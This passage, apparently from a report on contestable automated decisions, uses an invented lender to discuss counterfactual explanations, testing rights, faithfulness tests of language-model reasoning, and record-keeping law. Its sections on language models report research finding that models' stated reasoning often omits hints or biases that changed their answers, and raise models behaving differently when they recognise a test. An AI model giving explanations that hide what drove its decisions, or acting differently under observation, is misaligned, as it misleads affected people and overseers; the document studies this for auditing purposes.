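Huang and Grote use a lower standard. They count a decision as contestable if the person can obtain enough evidence to trigger a review, even if that evidence is not enough to overturn the decision. The German applicant has a good case by that standard. Her refusal turns into an acceptance when she asks for 38 more, which shows a serious possibility of error, even though it does not show which decision is wrong.

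Counterfactuals are strongest as evidence of discrimination. If an employer's model rejects a candidate but would have accepted him had he been white, he has good grounds for demanding that the employer revoke the decision, even if other changes would also have led the model to accept him. Freiesleben and colleagues' proofs do not contradict this, because they cover prediction errors, not discrimination.

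The difficulty is getting the right counterfactual. Someone who wants to succeed next time needs to know about things she can change, such as her debt, while someone who suspects discrimination needs to know about things she usually can't change, such as her race or age. A model might also accept a candidate only if he were both white and a man, so testing each characteristic separately would miss the problem. Three characteristics give 7 combinations to test, and ten give 1,023. An organisation that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can also leave out the embarrassing ones.

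Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find wrong data, since the one a person receives may not involve the mistake. Huang and Grote suggest that the organisation instead show the person its record and ask whether it is correct.

For other problems, Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own questions to the model, but only a limited number of times, because the answers can reveal private information or allow someone to reconstruct the model. People may also not know what to ask. In one example, a model predicts that a vegan has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The prediction makes sense for most vegans, who may get too little iron, but this man has a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron. He would need some medical knowledge to see why the prediction is probably wrong for him. Huang and Grote would provide case workers to help such people, though they leave open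 how much this help should cost.

### Rights to evidence

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes making this kind of access a legal right. He examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 finished cases where they had at least some access to evidence about the system, but in only 1 of the 11 where they had none. Among challengers with access, the success rate was about 94% both for those who had received a detailed explanation and for those who had received none.

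These figures do not show that access causes success. Lawyers may take only cases they can prove, and courts may grant access more readily when a case already looks strong. Stewart acknowledges both problems. He also classified all the cases himself, and two of his tables give different numbers of challengers who lost without access (10 and 12). The study is better evidence of what successful challenges have in common than of what a new right would achieve.

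In one of his examples, a case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, access let a US employment regulator compare results across applicants and show that the company's software filtered out people over 55. The company settled for $365,000. By contrast, a Wisconsin defendant, Eric Loomis, could not find out how COMPAS had weighted the information about him, and the state's supreme court upheld the use of his score. Six cases against online platforms failed despite full access because a US law shields platforms from liability.

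Under Stewart's proposal, a person would have 30 days after a decision to ask to test the system that made it. They could submit up to 50 altered versions of their data and see the resulting scores, but not the model's inner workings. In his hypothetical example, a hiring system rejects Maria, aged 58, with a score of 0.42 against a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, but would not automatically have to reverse the decision.

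The limit of 50 queries would make it harder to reconstruct or game the system. For fraud detection, Stewart would give access only to licensed representatives, to help keep thieves from exploiting it. An organisation could also cheat by making its system behave differently during tests, so he would have regulators carry out unannounced checks.

### Counting the errors that people get reversed

An organisation can find out how contestable its decisions are without waiting for such a right. It can give trial users decisions that contain known errors and count how many they get reversed. The invented lender could do this as follows:

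1. Write fictional applicants, each with a fact sheet that a trial user can treat as her own life.
2. Plant an error in some of the decisions. Run the model on the correct data as well, to confirm that each data error changes the result.
3. Include correct refusals, so that a user cannot assume that every decision is wrong.
4. Send each user the usual letter and let her use the usual appeals process, with any help that real applicants get.
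5. Have the usual staff decide the appeals on a copy of the system, without telling them which decisions contain errors.
6. Record who noticed the error, who appealed and who got the refusal reversed.

The users should resemble the lender's customers in education and experience, since its own employees would know too much. A second group could receive only the decision with no explanation, which would show how much the letter helps. The results might look like this:

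| What was wrong | Cases | User noticed | User appealed | Lender reversed the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped income | 40 | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| Overlooked job contract | 40 | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| Model wrong about this kind of applicant | 40 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Nothing | 40 | – | 8 | 1 |

The lender reversed only 13 of the 120 wrong refusals, or about 11%, for reasons that differed by type of error. Few users noticed a mistyped income, though most of those who did got the refusal reversed. The lender should enclose the figures it recorded and repeat the trial. Half the users with an overlooked contract appealed, and staff rejected most of their appeals. Clearer rules on new evidence might help those users, but a better letter would not. Hardly anyone noticed when the model itself was wrong, so the lender would have to look for such errors itself, for example by comparing equally good models.

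The test includes correct refusals to show whether staff reverse every refusal that anyone appeals. If they did, the lender would appear to correct errors well, but it would also be lending to people it had rightly refused.

Forty cases of each type are enough to reveal large failures but not small differences. Reversing 9 out of 40 is consistent with a true rate of about 12% to 38%. Real applicants may do better than the trial suggests because they have more at stake than someone playing a part, or worse because they may be short of time or afraid to complain. No law sets a pass mark, so the lender should choose one before it sees the results.

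Counting real appeals cannot replace the trial. If the lender receives only three appeals a year, its decisions may be excellent, or applicants may be unable to see what is wrong with the decisions.

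## Testing explanations given by language models

A scoring model returns a number that someone must explain by a separate method, whereas a language model can return a decision with reasons that most applicants could follow. Suppose the invented lender replaces its table of points with a language model that reads each applicant's whole file and writes "accept" or "refuse" and a paragraph of reasons. The lender could copy that paragraph into its letter, but it would first need to find out whether the reasons are true.

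### Why the stated reasons can be false

A language model generates reasons for its decisions as it generates any other text, one likely token at a time. Developers train it largely on text that people wrote, so its reasons for refusing a loan resemble those a loan officer might give. This process doesn't ensure that those reasons describe what led to the refusal.

In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic examined how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the sum, while another worked out the last digit. When researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. That method is correct, but the model had not used it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the calculations.

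Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is more likely to be faithful than reasons written afterwards, because the model uses it to generate the answer. But as Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, it may not contain everything the model used. The applicant's file is still part of the input, so a detail the reasoning never mentions can affect the decision or which arguments the model writes down.

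The same file can also produce different decisions, because the software usually draws tokens at random and one different word early in the reasoning can lead to a different argument. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that an unlikely draw can produce a false statement. They also report a 2024 finding by Singapore's central bank that there were generally no established methods for explaining the outputs of generative AI.

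### Changing one fact

The main way to test a model's stated reasons is to change one fact in a file and see whether the decision and the reasons both change. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a version that Atanasova and colleagues published in 2023, in which the tester inserts random adjectives into a text. If an inserted word changes the model's answer, the new explanation should contain that word.

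The invented lender could test whether its model's reasons reveal the influence of an applicant's address:

1. Run 200 files through the model and record each decision and its reasons.
2. Change the applicant's district in each file, leave everything else alone, and run the files again.
3. Set aside the files in which the decision stayed the same.
4. In the remaining files, check whether the reasons mention the district.

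Suppose the decision changes in 40 files and the reasons mention the district in 10 of them. The disclosure rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. In the other 30 files, the reasons omit a fact that appears to have changed the result. The rate excludes the 160 files with unchanged decisions, because reasons that leave out the district may be accurate if the district made no difference.

Some of the 40 changes may be due to chance. Suppose the new district turned 34 acceptances into refusals and 6 refusals into acceptances. Chance changes should split about evenly between the two directions. If the new district never helps anyone, the 6 new acceptances must be due to chance, and about 6 of the 34 new refusals probably are too. That leaves about 28 changes caused by the district. If all 10 mentions occurred among those 28, the disclosure rate would be 36%. The lender can check this estimate by running the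 original files twice and counting how many decisions change.

The tester also has to decide what counts as a mention. Arcuschin and colleagues treat a response as mentioning a fact if it dismisses the fact as irrelevant, but not if it merely repeats the fact from the file. That rule suits their aim of finding influences that a person reading the reasoning would never notice. A lender should be stricter, because if the district changed the decision and the applicant is told it played no part, the explanation is false.

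### How often models disclose an influence

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023. They added misleading cues to the instructions for reasoning tasks, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or a suggestion attributed to an authority. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models did not mention the cues in their written reasoning.

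In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length before answering. They planted hints in multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so a lender cannot assume that a detailed explanation discloses what influenced the decision. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some models used a hint while writing that they saw none in the question.

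Young repeated the experiment in 2026 on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer, and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the answer the hint suggested. The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint, for the five kinds made of added text.

| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
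|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer is correct | 54% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer as correct | 70% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 78% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without authorisation | 79% |

The overall rate was 70%, but it ranged from 40% for one model to 90% for another, with no clear relation to model size. Models were least likely to disclose the influence of an answer they had supposedly given earlier or of an expert's opinion. A loan file could easily contain similar cues, such as a previous refusal or a broker's recommendation.

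These rates are higher than Anthropic's, but that does not show that models have become more likely to disclose what influenced their answers. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75% of the hints in Young's experiment, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement. When he judged the same responses by a second method, the overall rate rose from 70% to 83%, and the rate for the professor's opinion rose from 54% to 97%. A supplier that advertises a high disclosure rate should therefore have to explain how it measured that rate.

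It also matters whether a lender shows the applicant the model's reasoning or its final answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements of influences in about 88% of the models' reasoning but only 29% of their final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The gap may exist because final answers are shorter, but a letter based on them would still omit influences that the reasoning mentions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) warns that reasoning text is less useful for monitoring if models systematically filter what reaches the answer. A lender should therefore store and test both texts if its provider makes them available.

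Explanations a model gives afterwards can be worse still. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences into models' reasoning and measured how often the models disclosed the sentences' influence when explaining their outputs. DeepSeek-R1 did so 35% of the time when the inserted reasoning was plausible and 5% when it was extreme.

Researchers disagree about how much an omission proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. An account can be true but incomplete. Young cites a related argument that written reasoning can help people detect dangerous behaviour even if it does not mirror the whole calculation. For a lender, however, an incomplete explanation can be a breach. Regulation B requires lenders to give every principal reason for a refusal, and a fact that turned an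 acceptance into a refusal is hard to dismiss as minor.

Planted hints are also easier to study than ordinary influences. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on hints but by only 2 points on more general questions. A lender should therefore test with the facts that appear in its files rather than rely on a good result from a hint test.

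### Loans, job applications and medical questions

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 2,500 invented loan applications, 1,336 job applications and 1,500 university applications. Software proposed facts that might influence the decisions, created two versions of each application and compared the results. It reported a fact if the fact had a statistically significant effect and the models cited it in their reasons in no more than 30% of the cases in which the decision changed.

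In a test concerning a sentence about the loan applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than others with identical finances. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses in which the decision changed. In one pair of applications, the reasoning for the refusal treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, while the reasoning for the approval treated the same ratio as outweighed by other strengths.

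A letter based on the first response would have named a ratio that was in the file, so an employee comparing the two would have found nothing wrong. Somebody would find the error only by changing the sentence about religion and running the application again.

A tester would be less likely to think of some of the other influences. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, approved loan applications written in a formal tone 4.4 points more often than informal ones. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women by 2.8 to 5.1 points, usually without citing gender. Grok 4.1 Fast had fewer hidden influences, partly because its reasoning included open discussion of applicants' likely backgrounds, which makes an influence easier to find but does not remove it.

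The experiment has limits. A rewritten application may differ in more than the intended fact, and a check for this problem removed 42% of the facts the software had proposed. The software can find only influences that it proposes for testing, and it detected 85% of the biases that the researchers deliberately hid in a model. The loan and university applications were synthetic and the models date from 2025, so a lender cannot assume that its own model has the same biases.

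*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. When a question included a hint naming a wrong answer, the models chose that answer in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while the other two models almost never did. The hint was blunt, and a model might reasonably have treated it as an instruction, but a patient reading an explanation that left it out would not have known where the answer came from.

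A language model's explanation can be unfaithful even when its answer is correct. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which covers 150 medical questions, found that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. A lender whose model predicts defaults accurately still has to test whether the model's explanations are faithful.

### Running the same file again

Repeating a run on an unchanged file tests whether the model's output is stable. The lender should check the decisions and the reasons separately, because the model may keep refusing an applicant but give different grounds.

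Suppose it runs one applicant's file 30 times and the model refuses her in 24 runs. The main reason is high debt in 15 of those refusals and short credit history in the other 9. The lender then changes each of these facts and runs each new version 30 times:

| Version of the file | Refusals in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 24 |
| Lower debt | 3 |
| Longer credit history | 23 |

Lowering her debt cuts the refusal rate from 80% to 10%, while lengthening her credit history makes almost no difference. The 9 responses that give her credit history as the reason are therefore misleading. If the lender had run the file once and copied the reasons into a letter, she would have had a 30% chance of receiving a misleading explanation.

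Karvonen and colleagues use the same approach, with 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They count a change to the prompt as having an effect if it moves the rate of some behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it moves the rate by 15 points or less. In 26 of 30 responses to one prompt, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce. The code used the names "max" and "min" for two values, although "max" was not the largest number the code could produce. When the researchers gave both values neutral names, the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses.

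An investigation of this kind, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about $1 to $2. A lender could probably afford that for a disputed refusal, and perhaps for every refusal. The lender could then defend a statement such as "Our system would almost certainly have accepted you if you'd had less debt." But the explanation would cover only the facts that someone thought to change in the experiments.

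The lender should run the altered file rather than ask the model what it would have done. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Both improved, but a different model trained on the same examples predicted the behaviour equally well, so the experiment gave no sign that a model has special knowledge of itself. Earlier research had produced mixed results.

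The repeated runs also show that the applicant was partly unlucky, since the model accepted her in 6 of 30 runs. With only 30 runs, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%. If it is 80%, deciding by the majority of 15 runs would reduce her chance of acceptance from 20% to about 0.4%. This would make the decision more repeatable but no easier to explain. If the runs split nearly evenly, the lender has a good reason to let a person decide.

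Setting the software to always choose the most likely token, as Young did, also makes runs agree, but harmless changes to the file may still alter the result. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* treats resistance to harmless rewording as a separate requirement from stability, so the lender should also reorder the documents or rephrase a sentence without changing any facts. The paper also warns that consistency is a misleading sign of faithfulness, as it is with attribution methods.

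### What reading the model's internals adds

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the model's internal activity and found that its explanation of how it added numbers did not match how it had added them. They built a stand-in for part of the model, made of units that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these units influenced one another as the answer was produced. They then altered the corresponding activity in the original model to see whether its output changed as expected.

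Researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A trace of the model's computation suggested that it first identified Texas and then its capital, Austin. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence of an intermediate step than a written claim by the model that it had thought of Texas.

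The method can also expose invented reasoning. When the researchers asked the model for the cosine of a large number, its explanation sometimes included a calculation, but they found no trace of the model having done it. When they suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it to find steps that would lead there.

But the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried. Even then, it captured a small fraction of what the model did, and its results were hypotheses that needed further experiments. Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of tens of words, and a loan file can contain thousands.

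Newer tools are faster, but they had not solved the problem by late 2026. Karvonen and colleagues tested three that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled concepts. The researchers gave another AI system a record of a model's behaviour and asked it to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools usually picked up both the relevant fact and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. Descriptions from one tool explicitly stated the cause in 0.6% of the cases where the change had an effect.

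Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* an improved way to read which concepts a model represents partway through its processing. The method recovered intermediate steps more reliably than earlier versions, but Anthropic asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. It might show that a model represented "insecure job" while reading a loan applicant's file, but the lender would still need to find out whether this affected the decision.

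The two best-known research teams in this area have moved towards more practical aims. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason for the change was concern that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

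Deployers cannot yet rely on these methods to explain one decision to one person. Many use a model through a supplier's service and cannot see its internal activity. A deployer that runs its own copy would get an incomplete account that needs expert interpretation, and would have to change the file and run the model again to confirm any cause it found. It could usually start with that experiment and skip the internal analysis.

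Reading a model's internals is more promising for questions that no simple edit can answer. Karvonen and colleagues mention the question of whether a model behaved differently because it recognised, without writing it down, that someone was testing it. This matters more to a regulator than to an individual applicant, because it could make the lender's system look better in every test than it is when making real decisions.

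### Letting the model only extract facts

A lender can avoid much of this difficulty by not letting the language model decide. The model could read payslips, bank statements and credit reports, and fill in the applicant's income, debt and length of credit history. The lender would then use its table of points to make the decision, and anyone could read the reasons from the table.

Young describes a related method for reasoning tasks, by Lyu and colleagues, in which a language model translates a question into computer code or another formal notation and ordinary software then works out the answer. People can therefore inspect the steps that produce the answer. Young notes that this doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can translate into such steps. Lending suits the method better, because much of a loan file consists of amounts and dates.

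The table would not explain why the model extracted a particular figure. The model might mistake a yearly bonus for monthly pay, or miss a second job. If it gets each field wrong in 2% of files, and the errors are independent, about 6% of files will have at least one error. The lender should compare a sample of the extracted data with the original documents, and send applicants the figures it used so that they can correct any errors.

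Fields that require judgement are riskier, because a model that records whether an applicant's job is "secure" is again making part of the decision for reasons nobody can read. The lender can test this by changing the applicant's name or religion and checking whether the entry changes. It is better to ask the model for facts, such as the type of contract and its end date, and let the table assign the points.

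This design also ignores any information the table has no field for. A signed contract for a better-paid job would not affect the score, so applicants would still need a way to show such evidence to a person. The lender's scores may also be less accurate if the language model would have made good use of the missing details.

The lender must also be careful if it uses a language model to present the table's results. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) describes a clinic that decides which patients with chest pain need a heart specialist the same day. With a simple weighted rule, staff can change one test result and see how that affects the decision. A language model asked about the same change replies that the effect depends on the overall picture. The paper warns that placing a language model on top of a readable rule can obscure the rule. If the lender uses a model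 to draft its letters, software should compare the reasons in each draft with those from the table before the lender sends it.

### Requiring evidence that a reviewer can check

Some tasks involve information that does not fit in a table. For example, a bank investigating fraud may need to make sense of emails, invoices and a customer's account of events. The bank could require the language model to support each reason with an exact quotation from the files. Software can check that the quotation appears in the files, and an employee can judge whether it supports the reason.

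Requiring an exact quotation for every reason is a good safeguard against invented facts, but it does not establish what caused the model's answer. In one of their experiments, Afolabi and colleagues required these quotations, then removed the quoted passages from the question one at a time and ran the model again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

The other 90% of the reasons may still be true despite that result. If two passages each support the same answer, removing either one may change nothing, just as a loan can still be refused when only one of two sufficient grounds for refusal is reset. The marker that replaced the missing text could also have affected the models. Still, a reviewer who had checked every quotation would not have known which ones affected the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that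 a checklist can verify what an explanation states but not why the model stated it. Finding that out requires an intervention, such as removing a passage.

As with the bank's fraud detector, the cause of the model's answer matters less if an employee investigates and bases the decision on what she finds. But if she only confirms that a quotation is genuine and then accepts the model's recommendation, that recommendation is in effect the decision.

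She may also miss evidence that the model left out. Suppose the model flags a payment and quotes an invoice on which the supplier's bank details differ from those on record. If the file also contains an email in which the supplier announced its new details, and the model does not quote it, the payment will look more suspicious than it is. Asking the model for evidence on both sides may help, but the model could still omit the email. The bank should have someone read a sample of complete files before seeing the model's quotations, list the important evidence, and count how much of it the model missed.

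## Testing whether a past decision can be reconstructed

The tests so far assume that the lender can still run the original model on the original data. People often ask for an explanation months after the decision, when the model or the data may have changed. The lender then has to reconstruct the decision, which means reproducing the output from the stored inputs, model version and settings.

Suppose the applicant who scored 50 asks in December why the invented lender refused her in April. She has since had a pay rise, and the lender's database holds only her current income, which is above the low band. An employee who applies the table of points to her current details gets a score of 20 and finds no reason for the refusal. If the lender had also changed its table over the summer, he might write a clear explanation of a decision the lender never made. The CJEU requires an account of the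 procedure "actually applied", so neither result would help him answer her.

### What the lender has to keep

| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The inputs as they stood on the day | Staff explain the applicant's current circumstances |
| The model version, including the code that prepares the inputs | A newer model gives a different score or different reasons |
| The threshold and any other rules applied to the score | Staff can rebuild the score but not the decision |
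| The explanation method, its reference cases and its random seed | The main reasons may change between runs |
| For a language model, the prompt, the settings, the full output and any documents the software retrieved for the model to read | Nobody knows what the model read |
| The reviewer's name, action and reasons | A human decision looks like an automatic one |
| The explanation sent | Nobody can compare it with the rebuilt one |

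Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or thresholds. With only the input and output, a lender can prove what the system returned but may be unable to find out why.

The reviewer's part of the record is easy to overlook because software does not generate it automatically. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which ordinary system logs do not capture. When the loan officer refused a man with 25 points because his job looked insecure, the model's log would have contained only the 25 points, without the officer's reason.

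People can also falsify records. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites research on how keeping records for accountability changes organisations. Most respondents who noticed a change thought it was positive, but some described colleagues adjusting the timing and content of records, or inventing them. The lender's software should therefore save each record at the time of the decision, and let staff add notes without overwriting anything.

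The lender can't keep everything forever, because the GDPR limits how long it may hold personal data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that records distinguish evidence withheld under a policy from evidence the system never captured. The same distinction is useful for deletions, because a tester who finds an empty income field needs to know whether the lender deleted the figure on schedule or failed to save it.

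### What the AI Act requires

From 2 December 2027, providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III must design them to log events automatically. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. It does not list explaining a decision to the person affected as a purpose.

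Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For a recruitment or credit system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that a provider could log enough to satisfy the article and still be unable to say which step determined a contested decision.

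Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for logs that deployers control. Banks and other regulated financial firms must keep the logs with the documents that EU financial law already requires.

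A lender that deleted all its records after six months could not explain a decision to an applicant who asked after eight. It might also breach the AI Act, because six months is only a minimum and hardly suits a system whose decisions people may challenge later. In the US, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications, the information used to evaluate them and the reasons given for 25 months after notifying the applicant. A sensible lender would keep its records for at least as long as people can complain or sue.

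Technical standards may later specify what the logs should contain. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, went out for comment in May. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither this draft nor its international counterpart was final. The European draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so a deployer will still have to decide what to record about its own reviewers and letters.

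### Rebuilding a sample of decisions

The lender can find out whether its records are good enough by trying to use them:

1. Draw past decisions at random from a complete list, such as the register of letters sent. A list taken from the archive would leave out any file the archive had lost.
2. Give each case number to an employee who had no part in the decision, and start timing.
3. Have her retrieve the stored inputs, model version and settings, and run the model.
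4. Have her generate the explanation again by the original method.
5. Compare the output, the decision and the explanation with those on record.
6. Note how long the work took and the cause of any difference.

The lender should define what counts as a failure before it starts testing. A file should fail if a necessary record is missing, if the reconstructed score or main reasons differ from the originals, or if the reconstruction would miss the legal deadline. If a person made or changed the decision, the file must also contain that person's reasons.

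A language model needs a looser comparison because its outputs vary. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading systems built on language models, describes an auditor who reruns a decision, gets a different answer and can't tell whether the cause is random sampling, a new model version or a changed input. If he has the original version and inputs, he can rule out the last two, then run the file 30 times, as in the earlier stability test. A recorded refusal is plausible if the model refuses in 24 of those runs, but needs investigating if it refuses in none.

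*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes rerunning a decision on its recorded inputs from asking a model to invent a reason afterwards. Asking the language model today why it refused someone in April falls into the second category, so it does not reconstruct the decision.

A perfect match does not prove that the original explanation was true, because a faulty tool will produce the same wrong explanation again. The tester should also run the reset test on the rebuilt model.

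The GDPR generally gives an organisation one month to answer a request, which it can extend by two months if requests are complex or numerous. The lender should therefore measure how many files it can reconstruct in a month, as well as how long each one takes. If a newspaper story prompts 200 requests and each reconstruction takes five hours, the work will take 1,000 hours. Three employees who each have 150 hours a month for it could do less than half of that work in the first month.

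### How many decisions to draw

If a proportion *p* of all decisions would fail the test, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no failures is:

> (1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 5%, the chance of finding no failures in a sample of 59 files is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. The chance is even smaller at higher rates, so if the lender finds no failures in 59 files, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. To support a rate below 1%, it needs 299 files without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Dividing 3 by the rate gives roughly the number of files needed.

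The lender can allow for a few failures by planning a larger sample:

| Failures allowed | Files needed for a rate below 5% | Files needed for a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

It has to choose the row in advance. Suppose it plans for 59 files, finds one failure and then draws 34 more to try to pass with 93. A lender with a true failure rate of 5% would pass this two-stage test about 7.5% of the time, which is too often for the result to support 95% confidence.

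A lender that keeps good records can also do badly on a small sample. If its true failure rate is 1%, it has a 45% chance of at least one failure among 59 files. A single failure means the sample cannot rule out a rate above 5%, but it doesn't show that the rate is that high.

The arithmetic assumes that every decision has the same chance of selection, that testers judge each file correctly, and that a missing file counts as a failure and is not replaced with another. It also assumes that the sample is small compared with the total number of decisions. If the lender had made only 100 decisions, 45 clean files would be enough to show that fewer than 5 would fail.

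An overall rate can hide a serious local problem. If a fault destroyed all the records from one week of the year, a sample of 59 would have about a 32% chance of missing that week entirely. If 5% of decisions went through a supplier's model, the sample would contain about three of them. The lender should draw a separate sample for each model and for decisions that staff changed, and test again after major updates. Even if the test finds no failures, the result applies only to the period the files came from.

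### When a supplier holds the evidence

A lender that buys scores may keep perfect records and still be unable to reconstruct a past decision, because only the supplier has the model. In a 2024 survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 46% said they only partly understood their AI and 34% said they understood it completely, but these figures are now out of date.

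*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports the findings of the regulators' next survey, published in October 2026. Of the respondents, 24% had deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. For third-party systems, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as most important, up from 35% in 2024.

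The two surveys reported firms' understanding differently, so their results don't necessarily show that it has declined. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part, with 105 of them completing the full survey, and that the regulators warned against direct comparisons with earlier years. Even so, the later figures suggest that firms now buy many of their most important systems without knowing them well. In the full survey, 94% of firms had firm-wide AI policies or similar standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring.

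The FCA spoke to about 140 firms during 2025. According to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026), firms found it difficult to assess whether suppliers' use of AI was compatible with their own approach to risk.

A deployer can respond in four ways, which it can also combine:

| Remedy | What it achieves | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The supplier keeps old versions, reports changes and helps with reconstruction | A small buyer may be unable to negotiate them |
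| Testing from outside | The deployer learns how the output responds to different inputs | It cannot test a version the supplier has withdrawn |
| Limiting use | An unexplained score no longer decides anything serious | Staff may follow the score anyway |
| Not buying | The deployer avoids the problem | It may lose a more accurate or useful tool |

The contract should require the supplier to attach a version number to every output, keep that version available for as long as the lender keeps its own files, and answer questions within a fixed number of days. It should also cover what happens if the supplier goes out of business. A supplier that claims trade secrets could agree to run the reconstruction itself while an independent expert watches. The lender should include the supplier's model in its sample, because it cannot know whether the supplier will meet these terms until it asks the supplier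 to reconstruct an old decision.

Testing from outside is much more useful on the day of the decision than eight months later. If the lender runs the reset test on each refusal before sending the letter and stores the results, it will have direct evidence of what affected the decision even after the supplier replaces the model. It can also rerun the same 200 test files every week. If their scores change without notice, the supplier has probably updated something.

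The lender could use a bought model only to suggest which files a loan officer should read first, and have her decide from the documents. The Federal Reserve and the other US agencies mention limits on use as a possible control when a bank needs a model before validation is complete. Limiting the model this way only works if the officer makes her own judgement instead of following the score.

Refusing to buy a third-party model is the safest choice for a lender that wants to be able to explain its decisions, and the UAE's rule on such models would sometimes require it. If Rudin is right, a lender using ordinary loan data may lose little accuracy by building a readable model instead. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that financial firms generally lack the money and computing power to develop their own language models. A firm could instead download one and run it on its own computers, where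 the version changes only when the firm changes it. This solves the problem of lost versions but doesn't make the model easier to interpret.

A lender that plans to use a model to refuse applications should make a fixed and recorded model version a condition of purchase. If it cannot get one, it would do better to use the model only for tasks where nobody will need to reconstruct the decision, such as sorting incoming mail.

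### Who acts on a failed test

The manager responsible for the decisions, such as the head of lending, should be accountable for a failed test. Developers can repair the software and the supplier can provide records, but neither owes the applicant an explanation. The testers should report to someone else, so that the manager cannot quietly drop a bad result.

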